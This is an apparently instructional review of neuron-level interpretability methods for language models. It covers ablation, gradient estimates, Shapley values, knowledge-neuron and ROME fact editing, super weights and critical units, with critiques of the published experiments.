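Removing each of Gemma 3 4B's neurons separately takes 348,160 runs for every prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects. The gradient ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the measure changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives this rate for every neuron at once. The estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is

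f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

When the neuron is set to zero, the estimated effect is −a times the gradient. In patching, a′ is the neuron's activation on the other input. Baroni and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for all the patching estimates together.

The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same all the way from a to a′. Suppose the measure rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of removing the neuron is also zero, although removing it would lower the measure by 1. *Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient along the path:

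IG = (a − a′) · ∫ ∂f/∂a at (a′ + t(a − a′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct answer, 1.

This method has no advantage for a single neuron, because one extra run with the neuron at a′ gives the same answer with less computation. It is useful when researchers change the activations of all the neurons in a layer together. Perhaps twenty steps give a score for every neuron, and the scores add up to the total change, apart from rounding error in the steps. However, each score is the neuron's share of a joint change, so it may differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

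Many researchers had blamed the errors in these estimates on LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this by retraining GPT-2 models to work without it. On 480 Mary-and-John prompts, the estimates for GPT-2 Small were no more accurate without LayerNorm than with it, so most of the error probably comes from other parts of the model. They replaced the entire residual stream at a position, a far bigger change than replacing one neuron's activation, so single-neuron estimates may be more accurate than theirs. Other methods, such as RelP, change how gradients pass through the nonlinear steps.

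### Two units that store grammatical number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) is an early study that shows how much one unit can matter in a language model. The researchers used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from word to word in memory cells. It had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text. They generated sentences in seven patterns of increasing difficulty, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time.

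Only two units, numbers 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance in the harder patterns. For sentences like "The boy near the car greets the guy", the accuracies were as follows (a dash means a loss of less than 10%):

| Start of the sentence | Unchanged | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
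| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural, and unit 988 when it is singular. Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit in the network, so they didn't use or need a separate set of random units for comparison. They also reproduced the key findings in networks trained from other random starting points.

The units' gates and weights fit this account. When a singular subject appears, unit 988 opens its input gate and stores a negative value. The input gate then closes, which keeps later nouns from changing the value, and the forget gate preserves it until the verb is due. The unit's output weights to singular verbs are also negative, so multiplying them by the stored value raises the probability of a singular verb. Unit 776 does the same for plurals. When the subject has the other number, each unit's input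 gate stays mostly closed and the unit stores little. Zero is therefore probably a fairly normal value for these units, which is a better reason for setting them to zero than most studies can give.

Another set of units seems to control when the number units store and release their values. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes one such unit, whose activity followed the link between the main subject and its verb across various sentence structures.

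In easy sentences, such as "The boy greets the guy", removing any single unit made no difference. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that units other than 776 and 988 also carried the subject's number. They trained a linear probe on all the other units' activations at the subject, then tested it on later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The probe worked well for a few words, but its AUC fell to zero around the second noun. An AUC of zero means that its answers were exactly reversed, so the other units now carried the second noun's number instead of the subject's. When no second noun comes before the verb, these units are enough, and removing unit 776 or 988 does little harm.

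Which units looked important therefore depended on the test sentences. On a mixed collection of natural sentences, setting unit 776 to zero lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but setting unit 988, the singular unit, to zero had no comparable effect, so a test on that collection alone would have missed it.

### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons in the last layer of language models have long output vectors but seem to do almost nothing to the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these *entropy neurons* work. (Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, so high entropy means low confidence.)

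Entropy neurons write almost entirely into directions of the residual stream that have very little direct influence on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, these directions make up about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. The neurons still affect the logits because LayerNorm divides the whole stream by its size just before the unembedding. Suppose the stream has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 14.1, so LayerNorm shrinks the rest of the stream by an extra factor of 1.41. A logit difference of 4 between the top two tokens falls to 2.8. If there were only those two tokens, the probability of the first would fall from 98% to 94%, but it would still rank first.

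To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this both normally and with the LayerNorm scale fixed at its original value, which blocks the indirect route. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B, where removing them changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

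An experimenter who checked only whether the top token changed would have concluded that these neurons do nothing. The shortcut of multiplying a neuron's column by the unembedding matrix would also have missed them. The shortcut can also be inaccurate for attention heads. Baroni and colleagues found that its error for heads in GPT-2 Small was on average about half the size of the true direct effect.

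Baroni and colleagues also checked the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. If these neurons work by changing the LayerNorm scale, they should have no effect in a model with a fixed scale. The top three entropy neurons were the same in the original model and in a version retrained without LayerNorm. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean changed the loss in the original but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was also much weaker than in the original in a third version, retrained for equally long with LayerNorm in place, so some of the disappearance could be due to the retraining.

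The result also follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because with a fixed scale, a neuron that writes only into directions the unembedding ignores can't change the output. The check is therefore less independent than it may look, but it does confirm that the neurons have no other important way to affect the output. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. This would be expected if they had lost a mechanism for lowering confidence, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed.

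### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht and colleagues ran a more complete set of tests on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find out how it answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 into February. Much of the addition happens in the MLP block of layer 18.

To find the neurons responsible, they first searched for a small set of residual-stream directions that carries the answer after this layer, meaning that copying the values along them from one prompt to another also transfers the answer. Then they measured what proportion of each neuron's output vector lies along these directions, and kept the 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) for which it was above 0.4, a cutoff they chose by eye.

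These are the accuracies for offsets within one cycle (up to seven days, twelve months or 24 hours) and for sums of two numbers up to 100:

| Task | Unchanged | Other neurons in layer 18 at zero | The 28 at zero | The 28 with signs flipped | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
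| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The table has no column for removing 28 random neurons, but the second column of results mostly compensates for this. Removing all the neurons in the layer except the chosen 28 lowers the addition score by only 8 points, so removing just 28 of those others would presumably lower it by much less. Removing the chosen 28 lowers it by 70 points. This is strong evidence that the chosen neurons are important and account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks. It isn't evidence that 28 neurons are enough for addition in general, since every other layer and all the attention heads were still working.

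Keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mostly on sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff probably excluded some neurons that matter for those sums. The effect also appeared with differently worded questions. For a question about the arrival of a birthday, for example, setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 34.1%, while keeping only them gave 51.5%.

Flipping the signs did more damage than removing the neurons because it gives the model a wrong answer instead of no answer. The neurons form groups, each of which tracks the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. In each group, the neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points to a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. Reversing all the signs turns the arrow by half a circle. For a sum of 22, the group with a cycle of 10 would then point to a last digit of 7, and the group with a cycle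 of 20 would point to 12 or 32. The groups now give wrong answers that also disagree with each other. (This is only approximate for a neuron like 1712, whose activation never changes sign on its own.)

Feucht and colleagues also removed two neurons, 1712 and 10297, which separate even sums from odd ones. Probability moved from the correct answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity. This result is more informative than a fall in accuracy would have been, because it tests a specific prediction about what the two neurons do.

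### Language neurons that don't help with tasks

Several groups have found neurons that are active mainly in one language, and that switching them off harms the model's text in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether turning such neurons up would improve the weaker languages of Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo.

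They selected the neurons in two ways. The first, called LAPE, takes the probability that a neuron is active in each language, rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

LAPE = −Σ P_l · log P_l

Low scores mark language-specific neurons. A neuron with shares of 0.8 for Hindi and 0.2 for English scores 0.50, while one with equal shares scores 0.69. The second method counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile of its values, so the result doesn't depend on which other languages are in the comparison.

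Mondal and colleagues trained the models on a task in English and tested them in other languages. During the test, they fixed the activations of the target language's neurons at their mean, 90th percentile, zero or 10th percentile, calculated from Wikipedia text. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, only 7 of the 48 combinations of model, method, language and value beat the unchanged model, by at most 0.6 points. On XQuAD, a question-answering test, a few combinations gained several points, but others lost many. Fixing the LAPE neurons at their 90th percentile lowered Llama's exact-match score in Chinese from 56 to 3, although this setting should have strengthened the model's Chinese.

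Mondal and colleagues favour the explanation that the neurons are polysemantic and also carry information needed for the task. But fixing many neurons at one value for every token would probably do harm even if each neuron tracked only language. Values that are normal for each neuron can be very abnormal in combination. In ordinary Chinese text, a neuron's activation is above its 90th percentile only a tenth of the time, and these neurons would rarely all be that high at once.

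Mondal and colleagues also argue that zero isn't a true "off" setting, because setting neurons to zero did little harm while setting them to the 10th percentile did a lot. That pattern holds for the neurons chosen by their percentile method, but not for those chosen by LAPE. With the percentile method's neurons in Mistral Nemo, the 10th percentile reduced the exact-match score to 0 in all three XQuAD languages, while zero barely changed it in two of them. With LAPE's neurons, zero lowered the model's scores from 39, 38 and 47 to 13, 22 and 14, and the 10th percentile did less harm than zero in two of the three languages, so the safest conclusion is that neither value is neutral.

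They then trained the attention layers and only the language neurons in the MLP layers, and again saw no improvement. Training random neurons instead gave similar results. The study is good evidence that a neuron's activity in a language is a poor guide to whether changing it will improve the model in that language. Some other set of neurons might still work.

### What a random control can show

In that last experiment, random neurons did as well as the chosen ones, which made the comparison informative. The comparison can be harder to interpret when random neurons do worse. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, studied how LLaMA3-8B moves from language-specific representations in its early layers to shared ones in the middle. Normally, an English sentence and its Japanese translation have more similar residual streams in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences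 do. Setting 1,000 selected neurons (0.2% of the total) to zero removed most of this difference, while doing the same to 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

This rules out that removing any 1,000 neurons would do the same. But, as with the hallucination neurons, the chosen neurons probably contribute more than random ones, because Tezuka and Inoue selected them by how far each moves the residual stream towards the centre of the shared region. A better control would remove neurons that are in the same layers and write equally long vectors in other directions.

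### Later layers can compensate

A neuron may have contributed to the output even if changing its activation has little effect, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when an attention layer was removed from a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads in models of various families and sizes. This compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

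Removing a head can lower the logit difference by less than the head contributed, and Rushing and Nanda trace part of this gap to LayerNorm. Suppose a model's components together produce a logit difference of 10, of which one head supplies 2. Removing the head leaves 8, but it also reduces the residual stream's norm, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. If this scales everything up by 5%, the difference is 8.4, and the measured loss is 1.6 instead of 2. They estimate that this can restore up to 30% of a head's direct contribution. A few later neurons that normally counteract the head's output account for another part of the gap. When the head is removed, these neurons write less, so they lower the correct answer's logit by less.

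A neuron that the model can manage without may still count as important, depending on the question. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know the effect of removing the neuron after the model has compensated, while explaining how the model produced a particular answer requires knowing the neuron's contribution in the normal run. Researchers can measure the direct part of that contribution by holding later components at their original values, as Stolfo and colleagues did with the LayerNorm scale. Most of the evidence for compensation comes from removing heads and layers, and it isn't clear how much of it happens for single MLP neurons, whose contributions are usually much smaller.

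### Effects that don't add up

Neurons in the same layer can also mask each other's effects. Suppose accuracy is 90% as long as either of two neurons is working and 50% when neither is. Removing one neuron doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 40 points, so testing neurons one at a time would miss both. If accuracy is instead 90% only when both neurons are working and 50% otherwise, removing either one lowers it by 40 points, and so does removing both. The single effects then add up to twice the joint effect.

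*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect fairly between the members of a group. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change that it makes when the neurons join the model one by one, over all possible orders. With n neurons in the group N, and v(S) for the model's score when only the set S is working, this is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out i

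In the first example, whichever neuron joins first adds 40 points and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 20 points, and the values add up to the true total.

In the second example, the first neuron adds nothing and the second adds 40, so each again gets 20. Shapley values therefore don't show whether neurons can stand in for each other or depend on each other. Researchers often want to know this, and they have to look at the single and joint removals to find out. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since even 28 neurons have 268 million subsets, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders. Ghorbani and Zou did this for an image classifier in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), replacing removed channels with their means, and found that removing the 30 highest-scoring channels was enough to destroy the network's accuracy.

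### Selective neurons and important neurons

If a unit responds strongly to one class of input, is it more important to the network than a unit that responds a little to everything? Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that is active only for one class scores 1. When they removed units one at a time, the selective ones did no more damage to overall accuracy than the others. This was an important warning, because researchers had tended to study the most selective units on the assumption that these mattered most.

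In a reply the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues accepted the result but questioned the measure, since overall accuracy hardly changes when a unit matters to only a few classes (as with the units for ski resorts). They therefore measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing a single unit often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes, and a unit's selectivity predicted well how much it mattered to an individual class. The two papers' findings are consistent, since selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters on average but a better guide to which inputs it matters for. Similarly, the singular unit in the LSTM has a large effect on "The boy near the cars" but little effect on the mixed collection.

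Even so, a neuron that responds to a concept may not help the model with that concept. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for neurons in small transformers whose activations distinguish the "agent" of a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. They removed these neurons and measured how well the model could then identify agents. The F1 score fell in the two smaller models but rose in the two larger ones, by 14.4 points in the largest. They conclude that such neurons help small models but interfere with larger ones.

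Their figures for these four models are weak evidence for that. The smallest model's score fell from 2.9% to zero, so it could hardly identify agents even before they removed the neurons. The scores come from single training runs, and the largest model's overall score also rose when they removed the neurons for time, place or manner instead, so some of the gain may be ordinary variation between runs. Griffiths and Musolesi provide better support, reporting the same trend in GPT-2 and Pythia models over five runs each, with random neurons as a control. But they trained the model on the task after setting the neurons' weights to zero, so the other neurons could take over. The experiment tests whether a model can learn the task without those neurons, and a model that learns it just as well may still have used them before.

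## Changing the weights of a neuron

Setting a neuron's down column to zero is the same experiment as setting its activation to zero on every input. For neuron i, the MLP block adds a_i · W_down[:, i] to the residual stream, and this product is zero if either factor is zero. Scaling works the same way, so Shabalin and Piotrowski, who multiplied the down columns of 41 neurons by −4, would have got the same replies by multiplying the activations by −4. In a gated block, setting a neuron's gate row or up row to zero also removes the neuron, because either change makes the activation zero. In GPT-2, each neuron also has an input bias b, so setting only its input weights to zero leaves it with a constant activation of σ(b).

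The drawbacks of zero ablation, such as removing a neuron's constant contribution along with its information, therefore apply to zeroed columns too.

Editing weights also allows changes that no ablation can make. A neuron in Gemma 3 4B has 7,680 weights (three vectors of 2,560 numbers each), and a researcher can change just one of them. Editing the gate or up row changes which texts activate the neuron, and editing the down column can make it write something it never wrote before. An ablation can be limited to one token of one prompt, but an edited weight acts at every token of every text, so researchers also need to check how the edit affects text unrelated to its purpose.

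### How much a single weight matters

The usual estimate comes from calculus. If δ is a list of small changes to the weights, the model's loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g holds the slope of the loss for each weight and H holds the second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes as each weight changes. In a fully trained model the slopes are close to zero on average over the training data, so the second term usually matters more. A model with 4 billion weights has about 16 quintillion second derivatives, so in practice people often keep only those that involve a single weight and ignore interactions.

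For a weight w in the down column of neuron i, the formula simplifies because the weight affects the output only through the contribution a_i · w that it makes to one coordinate of the residual stream. On a given token, the second-order change in the loss from removing the weight is ½(a_i · w)² times the curvature of the loss along that coordinate. The size of a weight alone is a poor guide to its importance, since a weight of 0.1 on a neuron with an activation of 500 contributes 50, while a weight of 1 on a neuron with an activation of 2 contributes 2.

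The estimate describes the loss only near the current weights, and it can be badly wrong for large changes. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, the logit difference in favour of the right one is 10, and one weight contributes 12 to that difference. The loss is almost flat at a difference of 10, so the estimate predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by 0.004. Removing it actually lowers the difference to −2 and raises the loss by 2.1, more than 500 times the predicted amount.

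### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that hold single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They built on the idea that an MLP block works like a memory, in which a neuron's input vector is a key that matches certain inputs and its down column is the value the block retrieves when the key matches.

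They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To find a fact's neurons, they took these steps:

1. *Write several prompts.* Each relation, such as "capital of", had about nine differently worded templates.
2. *Score every neuron.* For each prompt, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron's activation at the blank raises the probability of the right answer.
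3. *Apply a threshold.* They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as much as the best one.
4. *Compare prompts.* They kept only the neurons that most of the prompts had in common, which should remove those that respond to a particular wording. They adjusted the required share until a fact had between two and five neurons on average.

The final count averaged 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while two facts about different relations shared only 0.09.

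Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation changed the probability by less than 2%. The zeroing result is less informative than it seems, because integrated gradients for a single neuron measure the effect of setting it to zero, so Dai and colleagues had selected neurons for roughly the property they then tested. The doubling result is better evidence, since the selection didn't involve activations above the normal value. Their test on web text is also more independent. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on text that mentioned both parts of the fact, but 0.019 on text that mentioned just the first part (Ireland, but not Dublin).

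They then edited the weights to replace Dublin with another city. They subtracted the vector for "Dublin" from the down columns of the fact's neurons and added eight times the vector for the new city. The model's first choice changed for 48.5% of the facts and became the new answer for 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons never produced the new answer.

This control doesn't show that the fact was stored in those neurons. An edited column has an effect only when its neuron is active, and a random neuron is likely to be nearly inactive on any particular prompt. A fairer control would edit other neurons that are just as active at the blank.

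Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by setting the columns of 20 neurons to zero, which is ordinary zero ablation. They measured the result with *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is choosing between. Erasing place of birth raised perplexity on that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, but by only 1% on other relations. Erasing citizenship, occupation or place of work raised it by 37% to 141% on the target relation and by 4% to 10% on others. The damage was fairly specific, although the initial perplexity of 1,450 shows that the model was already poor at predicting birthplaces.

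### ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a layer's whole down matrix instead of a few columns.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. The model ran on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made it much less likely to say "Seattle". Further noisy runs patched in some values from the normal run to measure how much of the answer's probability this restored. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 of these points, mostly in the middle layers,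 compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token.

They therefore edited the down matrix W of one middle layer. Let k be the list of the layer's neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over 50 random preceding texts. Let v be an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, which they found by gradient descent. The edit is

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

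C records which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the edit from changing the layer's output on other text more than necessary. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, so the layer now produces the new output for this subject.

The edit adds some multiple of the same vector to every down column in the layer. Suppose the layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 1 on the subject, C has no effect, and the output needs to move by a vector r. The edit adds 0.3r to the first neuron's column and 0.1r to the second's, so the output moves by 3 × 0.3r + 1 × 0.1r = r. On a text where the activations are 1 and −3, the two additions cancel out. The edit can therefore single out a subject even if no individual neuron does, because it responds to a direction in the space of neuron activations.

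Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that they wrote for the purpose. These are results for GPT-2 XL:

| | New answer more likely than the true one | The same, in other wordings | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons edited | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

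In this model, editing the knowledge neurons does little better than leaving the model unedited. This doesn't refute the original results, which came from a different kind of model with one-word answers. Nor is this a fair comparison between editing four neurons and editing a layer, because ROME optimises the vector it writes, while the older method only adds a word's vector.

### What an edited fact amounts to

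Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, asked whether these methods find anything specific to facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar, using sentences in which BERT has to choose between, for example, "those horses" and "that horses". They found one neuron for plurals, number 1094 in layer 9, and one for singulars, number 2096 in layer 10 (counting from zero). The search selected the plural neuron in every pair with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron in 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

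Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "several" and "both", which the search hadn't used. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common before plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together in text, rather than knowledge of grammar.

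They also point out that the edits rarely changed the model's choice. Accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite tests from 2023 in which knowledge-neuron editing produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the collection.

The 5.2% seems weak evidence against a role for these neurons. Agreement between a determiner and the noun next to it is about the easiest kind, and Lakretz and colleagues found that removing any single unit made no difference in easy sentences, even though two of the units were essential in hard ones. The result for "scattered" is more informative about the neuron because it suggests that the neuron is better described as promoting words that tend to come before plural nouns.

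ROME changed the model's choice, but within narrow limits. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". A grammar edit that made the model write "The authors near the taxi drivers is" also had no effect on sentences about pilots.

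Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME works in one direction only, and the example of Rome and Italy confirms this. The failure with "tooth pain" is stronger evidence against the claim that ROME edits facts, because the meaning is the same and only the words differ. ROME takes its key from the activations on one name, and other names for the same thing may produce activations too different to match it.

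### Does it help to know where a fact is?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Meng and colleagues found that this was true on average. Edits to the middle layers, which tracing had also picked out, carried over best to other wordings. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to replace each one at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers people normally edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding how strongly tracing pointed to that layer for that fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful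 for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

The 94.7% is less dramatic than it sounds, because edits achieved on average over 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The near-uniform success is the more important finding, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Edits probably work at so many layers because the residual stream is a sum, so a large enough vector can outweigh what the other layers contribute about the old answer.

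The result also held for other editing methods, models and measures of success. Hase and colleagues then made the task more like tracing by having the edit restore the right answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some degree, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

The experiments cover whole layers, but the same reasoning applies to neurons. Dai and colleagues' 34.4% result shows that editing their neurons can give the model a new answer, but not that those neurons stored the old one.

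### Editing neurons since 2025

Researchers have recently moved towards editing behaviours as well as facts, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on 41 neurons for distress. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, mention other studies that made a model more or less aggressive by editing a small set of neurons, or intervened on the neurons behind its safety constraints. They also describe work on "super-neurons", which respond to an unusually large number of unrelated things. Amplifying these neurons steers a model strongly, but masking them has only a modest effect, so researchers who only masked them would underestimate how useful they are for control.

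The main difficulty in editing facts is still changing one without disturbing others. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that take images as well as text. The neurons it identified were better for suppressing the target fact than those from an earlier method, but the earlier method did less harm to other knowledge. Yihong Liu and colleagues (2025) studied neurons for whole relations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that Liu's team found that each relation depends on many neurons, some of them shared with other relations, and that switching off one relation's neurons can affect another relation. If that is typical, it will often be impossible to edit a handful of neurons without disturbing other knowledge.

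### The super weight

Some weight changes do far more damage than anyone intends. In Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, setting one particular weight to zero leaves the model unable to write. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found this weight in the down matrix of layer 2, where it determines how much neuron 7003 adds to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. They compared its removal with that of the 7,000 other largest weights, some of which are larger:

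| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights at zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| The super weight at zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The weight matters because its neuron is extremely active. Multiplying the weight by the neuron's activation produces an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream, which stays in the same place and at the same size through all the later layers. Removing the weight reduces this value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value, accuracy recovered only about 42% of what it had lost, so the weight must also act in some other way.

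A researcher can easily find super weights with a single prompt by recording the largest input and the largest output of every layer's down matrix and looking for a layer where both jump. The position of the largest input gives the neuron, and the position of the largest output gives the coordinate. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and the most in any model was six. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions left its super weights in the same places.

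Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026. When they removed weights at the published positions, perplexity rose sharply in all five models they tried, from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 10 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. But OLMo-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it, they removed the two largest weights instead, and this had no effect.

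They take this as a sign that not all models have super weights. This is weak evidence, because they chose the weights in those five models by size alone, and some of the 7,000 nearly harmless weights in Llama-7B were larger than the super weight. The result does confirm that size is a bad way to find super weights.

Another of their experiments shows that training important weights can make a model worse. They trained only the highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the down matrices raised it to 64%. The comparison with random weights is from a single run, and nearly all the weights in the failed runs must not have been super weights, since Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B. But the result fits the second-order formula, in which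 even a modest change to a weight raises the loss a lot if the loss curves steeply along that weight.

### Critical neurons

Qin and colleagues searched 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for small sets of units whose removal destroys the model. They added strong noise to the input and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Then they set units to zero one after another, from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 units.

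The damage came suddenly. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while removing its three critical units one by one. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after the first removal, 46% after the second and 0.0005% after the third. In two smaller models they tried every combination. These are the figures for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Critical units at zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
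| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

This is an extreme case of effects that don't add up, and no second-order estimate could have predicted it. Such an estimate calculates the effect of removing all four units from the effects of removing them singly and in pairs. Applied to the logarithm of these perplexities, it predicts about 23.

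The "neurons" in this study don't seem to be neurons in the usual sense. Qin and colleagues count 1.1 billion of them in a 72-billion-parameter model, while Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million MLP neurons. Most of the critical ones are in the "down_proj" component, which suggests that they are coordinates of an MLP block's output. Setting such a coordinate to zero has the same effect as setting a row of the down matrix to zero, so it also amounts to a weight change.

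Masking units in the gate and up projections, which does set ordinary neurons to zero, did far less damage. Masking the top 1,000 raised perplexity from 18 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 18 to 43 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. So the sudden collapse is good evidence that these models depend on a few output coordinates, but not that they depend on a few neurons.

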